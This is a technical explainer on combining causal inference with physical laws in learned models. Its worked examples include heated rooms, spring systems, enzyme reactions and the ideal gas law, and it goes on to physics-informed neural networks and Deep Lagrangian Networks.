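# Combining causal inference with physical constraints in learned models

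## What causal inference and physical laws each contribute

Causal inference is the branch of statistics and computer science that studies the effects of actions, such as what a drug does to a patient or what a tax does to prices. Physics-informed machine learning builds known physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, into models that learn from data. Both fields address the same weakness in ordinary machine learning. A model can predict further observations of a system very well and still be wrong about what happens when someone acts on the system or when conditions change. Yet the two fields have interacted less than one might expect. *When Physics Meets Machine Learning* (Meng, Seo and colleagues, 2022), a survey of physics-informed machine learning, found many methods for discovering causal structure from observations but few that used causal relations already known from physics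 to improve a learned model.

Heating and cooling buildings is a clear example of this weakness because the physics is simple. A controller that decides how hard to heat or cool a house needs a model of how the house responds. Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021), in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM, a standard neural network for sequences) on a building's past operation. The LSTM had a lower training error than their own network, which has the physics of heat flow in its structure, but it predicted a warmer room with the cooling on than with the heating on. The two networks were about equally accurate on held-out data, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have distinguished them. They attribute the LSTM's mistake to the fact that people heat buildings when it is cold and cool them when it is hot.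 Years of records may contain no heating in summer, so a network has no data from which to learn its effect.

*Modularized Neural Network Incorporating Physical Priors for Smart Building Control* (Jiang and Dong, 2024) compared an LSTM with a network built around the heat balance by letting each control the cooling of a simulated house in Denver. The LSTM predicted temperatures slightly better, but under its control the house accumulated 89 degree-hours outside the temperature limits, compared with 0.57 under the other network. One degree-hour is one degree too warm or too cold for one hour.

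A test on held-out data measures how well a model predicts data like its training data, but acting on a system can produce different data. A difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions of its use is called distribution shift. The weather or a new tenant can cause it. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) also counts interventions as a cause, because an action alters the process that generates the data. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (Camps-Valls, Gerhardus and colleagues, 2023) compares prediction without causal understanding to the Oracle of Delphi, whose forecasts were accurate but whose clients often came to harm.

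### A heated room

Suppose a room has reached steady state, so that it gains exactly as much heat as it loses. Let P be the heater's power, S the heat from the sun, T the indoor temperature and Tₒ the outdoor temperature. Heat leaks out in proportion to the temperature difference, so

P + S = k(T − Tₒ)

where k, the heat-loss coefficient, is 100 watts per kelvin. Warm days are also sunny ones, and S is 20·Tₒ watts with Tₒ in degrees Celsius. A thermostat holds T at 20 °C. The record covers outdoor temperatures from 0 to 16 °C. On a 5 °C day the room loses 1,500 W, of which the sun replaces 100 W and the heater 1,400 W.

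This equation is a physical constraint, a known law that a model must satisfy exactly or approximately. For example, it rules out the room settling at 25 °C with 1,400 W from the heater and 100 W from the sun on a 5 °C day. But the equation does not specify which quantities cause which. If P rises while T and S stay fixed, it gives a lower outdoor temperature, even though heating a room does not cool the street. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) argues more generally that many physical models of change over time are causal by construction, while descriptions of equilibrium may have no unique causal direction.

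A structural causal model supplies the direction. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each of which gives the way a variable's direct causes and some noise set its value. Writing ":=" for "takes its value from", the room becomes:

- Tₒ := W
- S := 20·W + U
- P := 100·(20 − Tₒ) − S
- T := Tₒ + (P + S)/100

W is the day's weather, expressed as a temperature, and U is any departure from the usual amount of sun. U is zero on every day in the record. The third line describes the thermostat. It replaces a feedback loop, in which the thermostat responds to the room and the heater changes the room, with the power at which the loop settles.

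An intervention sets a variable from outside, replacing whatever normally determines it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from conditioning, which means selecting the cases in which the variable happened to have that value. In the room example, conditioning on a heater power of 2,000 W selects only recorded days when it was 0 °C outside and 20 °C inside. Suppose someone instead disconnects the thermostat on a 10 °C day and forces the heater to 2,000 W. This replaces the third equation with P := 2,000 and leaves the other three unchanged. The outside temperature stays at 10 °C, the sun still provides 200 W, and the room reaches 32 °C.

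A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one particular case had someone acted differently. Kaddour and colleagues give the standard procedure in three steps: infer the noise from what happened, replace the equation for the variable being changed, and compute the result. For example, if the heater ran at only 1,200 W on a new day that was again 5 °C outside and 20 °C inside, the heat balance implies that the sun supplied 300 W, 200 W more than usual for that outdoor temperature. The counterfactual is that the room would have been at 8 °C that day with the heater off. Intervening to turn the heater off on an ordinary 5 °C day would give only 6 °C, because the sun would supply 200 W less.

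### What the thermostat hides

In the record, the heater's power ranges from 80 W to 2,000 W while the room stays at 20 °C. Heater power is therefore uncorrelated with room temperature, even though the heater warms the room. It is perfectly negatively correlated with outdoor temperature. Economists call this case Friedman's thermostat. According to *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017), Friedman introduced the analogy to describe a central bank controlling the money supply.

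The weather is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even where neither affects the other. In the room, the weather hides a real effect in the data, because the thermostat adds heat exactly when the weather takes it away. People usually worry about the opposite problem, where a confounder makes a nonexistent effect appear real.

Such a perfect cancellation does not depend on round numbers. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a simple controller for 1,000 seconds under a random disturbance. The correlation between the controller's output and the quantity it controlled was 0.002, even though the output acts directly on that quantity. The output's correlation with the disturbance was −0.999, although the disturbance influences the output only through the controlled quantity. The pattern persists when the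 parameters change because a controller's purpose is to hold something constant against disturbances. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume "faithfulness", roughly that causally connected variables will also be correlated, and Kennaway concludes that no such method applies to these systems.

### A fit that balances energy and is causally wrong

Physics looks like the obvious remedy. Suppose an analyst knows the law of heat loss but not the value of k, and has no measurement of the sun. She allows for stray heat with a constant, G, and fits

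P + G = k(T − Tₒ)

to the record. In that record P = 2,000 − 120·Tₒ on every single day. With T at 20, her equation becomes P = (20k − G) − k·Tₒ. Matching the slopes gives k = 120, and matching the constants gives G = 400. The fit is exact and there is no residual error to worry about. Energy balances on every day, and k is wrong by a fifth.

When the day is one degree warmer, the heater's power drops by 120 W, 100 W because less heat escapes through the walls and 20 W because the sun is stronger. The error arises because the fit attributes all 120 W to the walls.

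If someone disconnects the thermostat and adds 500 W of heat with the outdoor temperature fixed, the room warms by 500/100 = 5 K, but the fitted equation gives 500/120, or 4.17 K. The error can also appear when no one intervenes on the heater. On a clear, frosty day with 0 °C outside and 300 W of sun, holding the room at 20 °C takes 1,700 W, but the fitted equation gives 2,000 W.

More data of the same kind would not help. A quantity is identifiable when the assumptions, together with unlimited data of the kind available, leave only one possible value for it, and k is not identifiable from this record unless the analyst knows something about the sun. Each of the following reproduces every recorded day perfectly:

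| k (W/K) | Heat from the sun and other sources (W) | Warming from an extra 500 W (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20·Tₒ | 5.00 |
| 110 | 200 + 10·Tₒ | 4.55 |
| 120 | 400 | 4.17 |

The analyst arrived at 120 only because she assumed that the stray heat was constant. Different parameter values can fit the same data equally well, which modellers call equifinality. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* makes a parallel point about causal structure, where observational data are compatible with a class of causal graphs whose arrows differ. In the analyst's model, all the arrows are correct, but the data alone do not determine one of the coefficients.

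Like many advocates of physics in machine learning, Wang and Yu (2021) argue in *Physics-Guided Deep Learning for Dynamical Systems* that physical constraints lead to "guaranteed improvement in generalization to unknown environments", because the laws of physics stay the same from one setting to another. The laws do stay the same, but a parameter fitted within them can be wrong. If its value partly reflects the weather in the training data, it will fail when the weather changes. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) tested models on a building with several zones and found that a physics-informed network and an LSTM both gave physically inconsistent responses to heating and cooling, so the way a law is incorporated into the network evidently matters too.

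Making the model more flexible does not solve the problem either. A hybrid model consists of scientific equations and a neural network trained together. In one common form, which Wang and Yu describe, the network adds a correction to the prediction from physics. If a network that takes Tₒ as its input replaces the constant G, the model can fit the record with any value of k, because the network only has to learn the matching line in the table's middle column. The data therefore determine k less as the network gets better at fitting.

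Sunlight is also an unmeasured source of heat in real houses. Lee, Pergantis and Kircher (2026), in *Data-driven estimation of design heating loads for HVAC equipment sizing*, fitted this equation, including the constant, to 74 American houses to work out what size heater each needed. They used only night-time data, which excludes sunlight, and the fitted line explained an average of 89% of the variation in heat supply. When they used whole-day averages instead, the fit improved slightly and the estimated stray heat roughly doubled. They reasonably attributed the increase to sunlight. But a single constant cannot represent a heat source that varies with the weather, and this problem did not show up in the measure of fit, which improved.

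The law itself holds in a simulated building with no sun, where *Influence of weather natural variability on the thermal characterisation* (2020) reports an almost perfectly linear relationship between heating power and temperature difference (R² = 0.999). The slope served as the reference value for the building's heat loss.

### What an arrow leaves open

Causal knowledge without physical laws does not determine how a system responds outside the range of the data. In a causal graph, an arrow from heater power P to room temperature T means that changing P can change T when the other causes are held fixed. The arrow doesn't give the size or sign of the effect. If an experimenter sets the heater at random between 0 and 2,000 W and records the results, the data give the size of the effect across that range without a law of heat loss. They don't determine the effect at 3,000 W, because a response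 that flattens out above 2,000 W fits the arrow and the experiment as well as a straight line does.

The law fills that gap. Each additional watt raises the temperature by 1/k kelvin, whether the power is 300 W or 3,000 W, as long as k doesn't change, as it would if someone opened a window.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) ranks four kinds of model in a table. Physical models and structural causal models can both predict the effects of interventions and answer counterfactual questions. Causal graphs can only predict the effects of interventions. Purely statistical models predict only under unchanged conditions, but they are the only kind marked "yes" for learning from data, while the other three have a question mark.

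She could have avoided this error by varying P independently of the weather. For example, she could disconnect the thermostat and flip a coin each day to decide whether the heater gets an extra 500 W, allowing enough time for the room to settle. Over many days, the two groups would have the same weather and sun on average, so the 5 K difference between them would be due to the extra heat. Dividing 500 W by 5 K gives k = 100 W/K. She would not need to measure the sun, and once she had k, she could compute each day's solar gain from the balance. Alternatively, she could have measured S with a sunlight sensor or used records from nights, when S is zero.

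*ThermoForce* (Wang, 2026) tests an approach close to the coin toss in simulated buildings, where thermostat feedback can make a naive fit estimate a control effect near zero. Under Chicago's winter heating, a simple physical model fitted to ordinary operation forecast temperature best in the comparison, with a typical error of 0.761 K. But its error on the effect of a changed thermostat setting was 1.360 K, hardly better than the 1.439 K of a forecaster that ignored the heating. Wang's own model, which learned from one to three days of deliberate probing, reduced that error to 0.751 K. Some of the improvement must come from the probing itself, since the simple model was fitted only to ordinary operation.

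In the Phoenix cooling results, the simple physical model got the sign of the effect right on only 1% of time steps. But its effect error, 0.640 K, was the same as that of the forecaster with no cooling input, so the fitted effect was probably close to zero and only nominally in the wrong direction. The model also forecast badly in Phoenix, so Chicago is the clearer example of a model that predicts well but estimates the effects of actions poorly. Wang's probes came in pairs with identical weather, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real house, where random variation has to take the place of matched pairs.

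### Two meanings of "causality"

Some work on physics and neural networks uses "causality" differently, to mean that the solution at later times should follow from the solution at earlier times. A physics-informed neural network, in the narrow sense, takes a time and a position as inputs and returns an approximate solution to a differential equation. Training penalises the residual, the amount by which the output fails to satisfy the equation, at many times at once. The network can therefore achieve small residuals at late times while its solution at early times is still wrong.

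*Respecting causality is all you need for training physics-informed neural networks* (Wang, Sankaran and Perdikaris, 2022) attributes the failure of such networks on chaotic and turbulent systems to training that ignores the order of events. It changes the loss so that training reduces the residuals at earlier times before putting weight on later ones. *CI-PINN* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also treats causality as time order, but builds it into the network itself, so that each layer draws only on features from the present and the past. In its test on the Allen–Cahn equation, a standard benchmark, an ordinary network had a large residual near the start, and its solution stayed wrong even as the later residuals fell.

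This is a real problem and a useful remedy, but it concerns the accurate solution of an equation whose form and coefficients are already settled. Interventions and confounders do not come into it. While the heated room is still warming up, it obeys

C·dT/dt = P + S − k(T − Tₒ)

where C is the heat capacity of the room. A network could solve this equation in flawless time order from the moment someone adds 500 W, and with k at 120 it would still settle 4.17 K higher.

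## Writing physical laws as a causal model

The left-hand side of the equation for the warming room is the rate of change of one variable, the indoor temperature, so the equation describes what makes that variable rise or fall. The steady-state balance lacks this causal information because the rate is zero once the room has settled.

Many scientific models are systems of such differential equations, with one equation for each variable's rate of change. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, define an intervention that holds a variable in such a system at a chosen value. The variable starts at that value, and its equation is replaced with one that sets its rate of change to zero. All the other equations stay the same. Adding a term κ(ξ − X) to the rate of change of X approximates this intervention physically by pushing X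 towards the target ξ. As κ grows without limit, this term overrides everything else that acts on X. A simple thermostat works this way with a finite κ.

The definition also covers feedback. Boeken and Mooij (2026), in *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations*, illustrate this with three *E. coli* genes, where lacI inhibits tetR, tetR inhibits cI, and cI inhibits lacI. To model knocking out lacI, they replace the equation for its messenger RNA with the constant zero. In their simulation, tetR then rises to high levels because nothing inhibits it, and it suppresses cI. The change in cI does not affect lacI, because lacI's messenger RNA is now fixed at zero.

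Boeken and Mooij also point out that rewriting a system algebraically can preserve its solutions while changing the effects of interventions. Each equation therefore has to be true and also describe the mechanism that sets its own variable.

### When a resting state has a structural causal model

Often only the resting state matters, or only the resting state is in the data. Mooij and colleagues work out when a structural causal model can describe it, using a chain of masses and springs as their example. Here is a small version. Two masses sit in a row between walls 3 metres apart, with three identical springs connecting wall, mass, mass and wall. Each spring has a natural length of 1 metre. Friction eventually brings the masses to rest at positions Q₁ and Q₂, where the forces on each mass cancel:

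- Mass 1: 0 = Q₂ − 2Q₁
- Mass 2: 0 = 3 + Q₁ − 2Q₂

The solution is Q₁ = 1 and Q₂ = 2. Suppose someone holds the second mass at 2.4 metres. Their hand now exerts a force on that mass, so the springs' forces on it no longer cancel and its equation no longer applies. The first equation still applies and puts the first mass at 1.2 metres. Removing the first equation instead of the second would wrongly give 1.8 metres.

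The prediction therefore depends on knowing which equation belongs to which mass. In the differential equations, the variable on the left-hand side supplies this information. It disappears when all the left-hand sides become zero, and Mooij and colleagues preserve it by labelling each equilibrium equation with its variable. Solving each labelled equation for its own variable gives a structural causal model:

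- Q₁ := Q₂/2
- Q₂ := (3 + Q₁)/2

This model has a cycle because each mass's position depends on the other's. The cycle summarizes where the masses come to rest and does not mean that they affect each other instantaneously.

The construction works under a condition called structural stability. Every variable must have some set of other variables, including all its direct causes, such that holding the set fixed at any values makes the system settle into a single state, wherever it started. The variable's resting value is then a function of its causes. Mooij and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that if a system meets this condition both before and after an intervention, intervening on the differential equations and then deriving the causal model gives the same result as deriving the model first and then intervening on it. If the system also always settles into a single state under the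 intervention, that state is the only solution of the resulting model.

A variable's own value must therefore appear in its rate equation, or nothing would bring it to rest. In the room, heat loss stabilizes the temperature because a warmer room loses heat faster. The structural causal model also contains no information about speed. Two rooms with the same heat-loss coefficient but different heat capacities have the same model, though one may take hours longer to warm up.

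The standard predator–prey equations fail the condition because the two populations oscillate forever around a point of balance. Without its walls, the spring example would also fail, because the masses' total momentum would keep its initial value and their motion would depend on it. Mooij and colleagues left such conserved quantities to later work.

### Adding noise

In a stochastic differential equation, a variable's change over a short interval has a predictable part and a random part. *Causal interpretation of stochastic differential equations* (Sokol and Hansen, 2013) defines an intervention on such a system as deleting the equation of the variable being held fixed and substituting the fixed value wherever that variable appears in the other equations.

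The rule comes from chemistry. Suppose a chemical y flows in at a constant rate and gradually turns into x, and both also decay. If a chemist holds the concentration of y fixed, x forms at a constant average rate and decays as before. Deriving the new equation for x from these reactions gives the same result as deletion and substitution.

To connect the rule with structural causal models, Sokol and Hansen divide time into short steps. Each variable's value is then a function of the values one step earlier and some new noise, so the result is an ordinary structural causal model without cycles. They prove that intervening on this model and then shrinking the steps to zero gives the same result as their definition, as long as the coefficients vary smoothly enough.

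The definition assumes that the intervention does not directly affect the noise, which generally cannot be tested from data. Sokol and Hansen give a case where the definition fails. In a simple version, X is a velocity that starts at zero and fluctuates at random, and Y is its square, which is proportional to kinetic energy. If someone holds X at 2, Y should be 4. But Y also satisfies a stochastic equation driven by the same noise as X. Deleting the equation for X and substituting X = 2 into the equation for Y gives Y = t + 4W, where t is time and W is the accumulated noise. The energy would then drift and fluctuate while the velocity stayed constant. The equation for Y correctly describes its path but is not the mechanism that determines it. Boeken and Mooij's more general systems can include a direct relation such as Y := X², which gives the right answer.

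Sokol and Hansen's main theorem concerns what observation alone can determine when the noise is a Lévy process, such as ordinary Brownian motion. The increments of a Lévy process over separate intervals are independent, and their distributions depend only on the intervals' length. With such noise, the way the undisturbed system tends to change over very short times determines the distribution of outcomes after any intervention of this kind. Sokol and Hansen also construct two systems with different causal arrows that behave identically, both when left alone and under intervention.

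The theorem assumes a record of every variable and enough variation to show how the system moves from each state. The heated room met neither condition, since the analyst had no record of the sun and the room never left 20 °C. The theorem is therefore consistent with unlimited data failing to determine k there. Sokol and Hansen leave the case of unrecorded variables open. They also take the equations as given, whereas Chen, Shi and Yue (2026), in *Causal Discovery from Heteroscedastic Stochastic Dynamical Systems under Imperfect Physical Models*, try to learn unknown causal links from data.

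### What the ideal gas law leaves out

Many physical laws include no rate equations. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, for example, relates the pressure P, the volume V, the amount of gas n and the temperature T, with R a constant. One mole of gas at 300 K and 100 kPa occupies 24.9 litres. Heating it to 360 K in a rigid container raises the pressure by 20% to 120 kPa. If the gas is heated under a freely moving piston, the pressure stays at 100 kPa and the volume rises by 20% to 29.9 litres. If a spring behind the piston keeps pressure proportional to volume, both rise by about 9.5%.

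The law holds in all three final states, so it cannot determine which one will occur. That depends on the container. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* describes the approach to equilibrium at a given volume and temperature with the equation

dP/dt = α(nRT/V − P)

in which the pressure moves towards nRT/V at a speed set by α. This is a simplified description and not a derivation from the motion of molecules. For the free piston, a similar equation would have dV/dt on the left and move the volume towards nRT/P. Setting the rate to zero in either equation gives PV = nRT, and the difference between the containers disappears.

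A structural causal model requires the direction of each causal relation to be specified in advance. P := nRT/V is right for the rigid container but wrong for the free piston. This is not a problem for an engineer who will only ever use one container. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, has argued that equilibrium relations need no special treatment because they follow from a more detailed model in which every mechanism has a direction. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* accepts this and argues that the more detailed model is the system of differential equations, which the equilibrium law summarises. This model is hard to use in practice because people often know the equilibrium law but not the differential equations.

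### A reaction whose resting state depends on its start

Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, show that equilibrium equations can lose more than the direction of an arrow. Their example is a common biochemical reaction. A substrate with concentration S flows in at a constant rate and binds to free enzyme, E, to form a complex, C. The complex either falls apart again or turns the substrate into a product and releases the enzyme. The product then flows out. With every rate constant equal to 1, the equations are:

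- dS/dt = 1 − SE + C
- dE/dt = −SE + 2C
- dC/dt = SE − 2C

When the rates are all zero, C = 1 and SE = 2. Infinitely many pairs of S and E satisfy this, including S = 2 with E = 1 and S = 1 with E = 2. But enzyme only moves between its free and bound forms, so the second and third rates always add up to zero and the total E + C keeps its starting value. The reaction settles at E = 1 and S = 2 if that total is 2, and at E = 2 and S = 1 if it is 3.

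A structural causal model cannot express this. If an experimenter holds every variable except S fixed, S settles at (1 + C)/E from any starting value, so a model that predicts this experiment correctly must contain S := (1 + C)/E. The same argument for the other variables gives E := 2C/S and C := SE/2. None of these equations contains the starting amount of enzyme, and together they are satisfied by every pair of S and E values with SE = 2. Blom and colleagues conclude that no structural causal model of these concentrations gives the right resting state under every intervention.

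For a starting total of 2, the obvious repair is to write E := 2 − C. This gives the right resting state when nobody intervenes, but it can fail under an intervention. If someone holds S at 4 and C at 1, keeping C steady means adding or removing complex, so the total enzyme can change and the closed system's conservation law no longer applies. Free enzyme settles at 2C/S = 0.5, while the repaired equation gives 1.

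Blom and colleagues' solution, a causal constraints model, keeps both equations and records when each applies. Every constraint comes with an activation set, which lists the interventions under which it holds. For example, supply might equal demand even when someone changes the supply, but not when someone fixes the price. The reaction needs these constraints, plus one for the product that does not affect the others:

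| Constraint | Reason | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + C = SE | S is at rest | Unless someone holds S |
| SE = 2C | E is at rest | Unless someone holds E |
| SE = 2C | C is at rest | Unless someone holds C |
| E + C = starting total | The amount of enzyme is constant | Unless someone holds E or C |
| S − E = starting difference | S and E change at the same rate when C is 1 | Only if someone holds C, and neither S nor E |

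We can predict the effect of an intervention by adding the chosen value, removing the constraints that no longer apply, and solving the remaining equations. Holding S at 4 leaves 4E = 2C and E + C = 2, so C settles at 1.33. If E and C started with a total of 3 instead, C would settle at 2. Holding E at 2 gives C = 1 and S = 1 whatever the starting amounts.

Holding C at 1.5 leaves two contradictory constraints, SE = 2.5 and SE = 3. The model has no solution, which is correct, because free enzyme builds up without limit and the reaction never settles. The same approach works for the predator–prey equations. Holding the number of predators above a threshold makes the prey die out. If the number is held below the threshold, the prey multiply forever and the model has no solution.

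Blom and colleagues prove that a causal constraints model exists for any system whose differential equations have a unique solution under each intervention. However, these models had no graphs when they were proposed, and much of causal inference relies on graphs. The extra generality may also be unnecessary, depending on which interventions are possible. If nobody can hold the complex steady, a structural causal model is enough. For a starting total of 2, this model includes S := 2/E and E := 4/(2 + S), and it correctly predicts the effects of every intervention on the substrate, free enzyme and product.

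### Two other ways to include a law without an arrow

For the ideal gas, Blom and colleagues use a constraint that applies under every intervention. In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) make all their constraints apply under every intervention. They add a set of permitted states to an ordinary structural causal model. Some variables may have no equation, in which case the constraints determine or limit their values. They focus mainly on relations that are true by definition, such as unit conversions.

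Their framework needs a second operation besides intervention, which they call disconnection. Suppose the weather sets the temperature at 35 °C, and a patient gets heatstroke at 40 °C or above. If someone sets the Fahrenheit variable to 104, which equals 40 °C, while the Celsius equation still gives 35, the two values violate the conversion formula and the model has no permitted state. Disconnecting the Celsius variable removes its equation without choosing a value for it. The conversion formula then gives 40 °C, and the patient gets heatstroke.

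Disconnection also makes vague interventions precise. Total cholesterol is the sum of three kinds: LDL, which promotes plaque in the arteries; HDL, which reduces it; and VLDL. If someone raises the total by 20 units and disconnects only LDL, LDL rises by the full 20 units and plaque gets worse, whereas disconnecting only HDL decreases plaque. Similarly, in a model of the gas where pressure and volume each have an equation that keeps them at their present values, setting T to 360 K and disconnecting the pressure describes the rigid container, while disconnecting the volume instead describes the free piston.

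*Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* proposes a third approach, in which a law without a direction is called a "causal zero". An intervention has to name both a driver, the variable that someone sets, and a target, the variable that responds. With temperature as the driver and pressure as the target, the gas law becomes P := nRT/V. With volume as the target it becomes V := nRT/P. The result is an ordinary structural causal model without cycles if three conditions hold:

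- The law has a well-defined solution for the target near the values in question.
- The chosen values are compatible with each other and with the rest of the model.
- The new arrows do not create a cycle.

Being able to solve an equation for a variable does not make that variable an effect. The paper gives the example of F = ma. An engineer can calculate the force that would produce a desired acceleration, but the force still causes the acceleration.

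The paper describes its advance over causal constraints models as narrow, which seems fair. A causal constraints model also gives 120 kPa once the modeller adds a constraint that the volume is 24.9 litres unless someone changes it. Naming a target is a convenient way to record the same fact about the container. Either way, the modeller has to know that fact, because the gas law doesn't contain it. The paper also leaves open whether its extended rules are enough to derive every causal effect that the data and assumptions determine.

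### An intervention that would break the law

Suppose someone asks what would happen if they held one mole of gas at 360 K, 24.9 litres and 100 kPa together, but the ideal gas law gives 120 kPa at that temperature and volume. The table compares this request with setting only the temperature. The structural causal model has P := nRT/V and a fixed volume, and the causal constraints model contains only the gas law.

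| Model | Set T to 360 K, with nothing said about P or V | Hold 360 K, 24.9 litres and 100 kPa |
|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 120 kPa | Accepts the values and violates the law |
| Causal constraints model | Many solutions | No solution |
| Causal model with constraints | No solution until the modeller disconnects P or V | No solution, so every claim about the outcome counts as true |
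| Causal zero | Incomplete until the modeller names a target | Not admissible |

The three newer frameworks all reject the impossible intervention, but the rejection does not mean the same thing in each. A causal constraints model returns "no solution" both for an impossible intervention and for one after which the reaction never settles, so its output does not distinguish the two cases.

Beckers and colleagues count a claim about an intervention as true if it holds in every permitted state that could result. If there are no such states, every claim is true by default, including both "the container would burst" and "the container would not burst". A program that only checked whether a plan would keep the pressure within limits would therefore approve an impossible plan, so it should first check that a solution exists. With causal zeros, the request fails the compatibility condition and produces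 no prediction that could be misread, which makes this the safest of the three responses for someone who might not notice the contradiction.

A laboratory could produce those three readings without violating any law by opening a valve and letting a sixth of the gas escape, so that n falls to 0.83 moles. The model has no solution because it treats n as a constant. If people can carry out an intervention and the system settles, but the model has no solution for it, the model has probably left something out.

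### Choosing a representation

1. List the actions that matter and say what each one physically does. "Heat the gas to 360 K" is incomplete without the container.
2. Write a rate equation for each variable if the mechanisms are known, and note which equation each action replaces. If the question is about timing, or the system never settles, use these equations directly.
3. If only the resting state matters, check whether the system settles into the same state from every starting point, both undisturbed and under each planned action. If it does, and each variable's resting value depends only on its direct causes, use a structural causal model.
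4. If the resting state depends on the starting point, find the conserved quantities and the actions that would change them. Use a causal constraints model, unless a structural causal model covers every action that anyone can perform.
5. If there is a law but no rate equation, keep the law as a constraint. For each action, state which variable responds, either by disconnecting it or by naming it as the target.
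6. If an action has no solution, find out whether the system never settles, the action is impossible, or the model lacks a variable.

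## Choosing how a physical law enters the network

After writing a law in causal form, a modeller still has to decide how a neural network will use it. Meng and colleagues sort the methods by whether physics enters through the training data, the network's architecture or the optimisation of its weights. A penalty during optimisation discourages predictions that break the law, while a suitable architecture makes them impossible. Another common approach keeps the scientific equations and trains a network to correct them or set their parameters.

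### A penalty in the training loss

In a physics-informed neural network (PINN), the penalty is on the residual. If the network predicts the warming room's temperature as T̂(t), the residual is

r(t) = C·dT̂/dt − P − S + k(T̂ − Tₒ)

which is the number of watts by which the predicted curve fails to balance energy at time t. Training minimises

loss = average of (T̂ − measured T)² + λ × average of r²

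The first average is over the measurements. The second is over collocation points, which are times the modeller chooses. It needs no measurements because software can differentiate the network exactly. The weight λ sets how much the law counts relative to the data.

According to the review *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data* (2026), a PINN usually represents the solution to one problem. To predict the effect of an extra 500 W, the modeller changes P in the residual and retrains the network. If nobody has measured the room with the extra heat, the prediction comes entirely from the equation, so its accuracy depends on the value of k.

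The penalty does not guarantee that the network satisfies the equation. In *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, Andersen and Matsubara (2026) plotted the residual for equations on which PINNs often reach a low loss but a wrong solution. The residual was small at the collocation points and large elsewhere. The failures disappeared when they added regularisation to discourage overfitting, and their best version needed up to 23 times fewer collocation points.

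Even a residual that is small everywhere can allow a large error. Let e be the difference between the predicted and true temperatures. Subtracting the true equation from the residual gives

C·de/dt = r − k·e

If the residual never exceeds 50 W, the error eventually settles within 50/k. That is 0.5 K in the room, where k is 100 W/K, but 10 K in a very well insulated room where k is 5 W/K. *When and why can integral constraints improve the accuracy* (2026) studies how the error depends on such parameters in partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary in space as well as time. In some parameter ranges, it constructs approximations with a small loss but a large error. Adding a constraint on an integral, such as a total over the whole region, controls that part of the error whatever the parameter's value.

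*Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) uses similar reasoning to check a network after training. It calculates bounds on the error from an upper limit on the residual and the mismatch at the starting time. The error here is the distance from the exact solution of the assumed equation, so the bounds cannot reveal a wrong value of k.

Comparing two networks by their residuals can also favour the worse one. Many physical systems have an equation of motion and a separate constraint, such as a fluid's volume staying the same. *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) compares solvers that differ only in how they impose such a constraint. The solver that imposes it through a penalty tends to reach a lower residual in the equation of motion because it can violate the constraint. Ranking by residual then selects it over the solver that satisfies the constraint exactly.

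### A law the network cannot break

Some conditions are easy to satisfy exactly. If the room starts at 20 °C, the modeller can define the prediction as

T̂(t) = 20 + t·N(t)

where N is the network. The prediction at t = 0 is then 20 °C whatever the network's weights are. *Adaptive Hard-Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Boundary-Constrained PDE Solving* (2026) does the same for fixed values at the edges of a region and leaves the differential equation itself as a penalty. Such a network is exact at those edges and approximate inside.

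*Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) argues that safety-critical systems need more than a penalty, because small violations can compound over a long prediction. For machines with rigid parts, such as robot arms, an architecture can make every prediction obey the laws of mechanics.

The best-known example is the Deep Lagrangian Network of Lutter, Ritter and Peters (2019), in *Deep Lagrangian Networks*. Let q be the list of joint positions, q̇ their velocities and q̈ their accelerations. The inertia matrix H(q) describes how strongly the machine resists acceleration in each position, and the potential V(q) is its energy due to gravity. The Lagrangian is kinetic energy minus potential energy:

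L = ½ q̇ᵀH(q)q̇ − V(q)

The Euler–Lagrange equation, a standard result in mechanics, relates L to the motor forces τ:

d/dt(∂L/∂q̇) − ∂L/∂q = τ

The equation of motion follows in three steps:

1. Differentiating L by velocity gives the momentum, H(q)q̇.
2. Differentiating the momentum by time gives Hq̈ + Ḣq̇. The second term appears because the inertia changes as the machine moves.
3. Differentiating L by position gives ½ ∂(q̇ᵀHq̇)/∂q − ∂V/∂q.

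Subtracting the third result from the second gives

Hq̈ + [Ḣq̇ − ½ ∂(q̇ᵀHq̇)/∂q] + ∂V/∂q = τ

The bracket contains the Coriolis and centrifugal forces, and the last term on the left is gravity. A network that outputs H and V needs no separate outputs for these forces, because differentiating H and V with respect to position gives them.

For example, suppose a 2 kg mass slides along a light arm that swings in a vertical plane. Let r be the mass's distance from the pivot and θ the arm's angle above the horizontal. The inertia matrix has 2 and 2r² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and V = 19.6·r·sin θ. The equation of motion becomes:

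- Along the arm: 2r̈ − 2rθ̇² + 19.6·sin θ = τᵣ
- Around the pivot: 2r²θ̈ + 4rṙθ̇ + 19.6·r·cos θ = τ_θ

The centrifugal term, 2rθ̇², and the Coriolis term, 4rṙθ̇, both come from differentiating the single entry 2r². At r = 0.5 m and a turning rate of 3 radians per second, the centrifugal term is 9 N. A network that has learned how the inertia depends on r can compute this value even if the arm never turned that fast in the training data. Lutter and colleagues make the same point about their network, whose learned functions depend on position, not speed.

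The network must also output a physically possible inertia matrix, which is symmetric and gives every movement positive kinetic energy. Lutter and colleagues have the network output a triangular matrix A with a positive diagonal and compute the inertia matrix as H = AAᵀ, which has both properties for any weights. Training compares predicted motor forces with measured ones. Because H is always invertible, the same network can also predict the acceleration a given force will cause.

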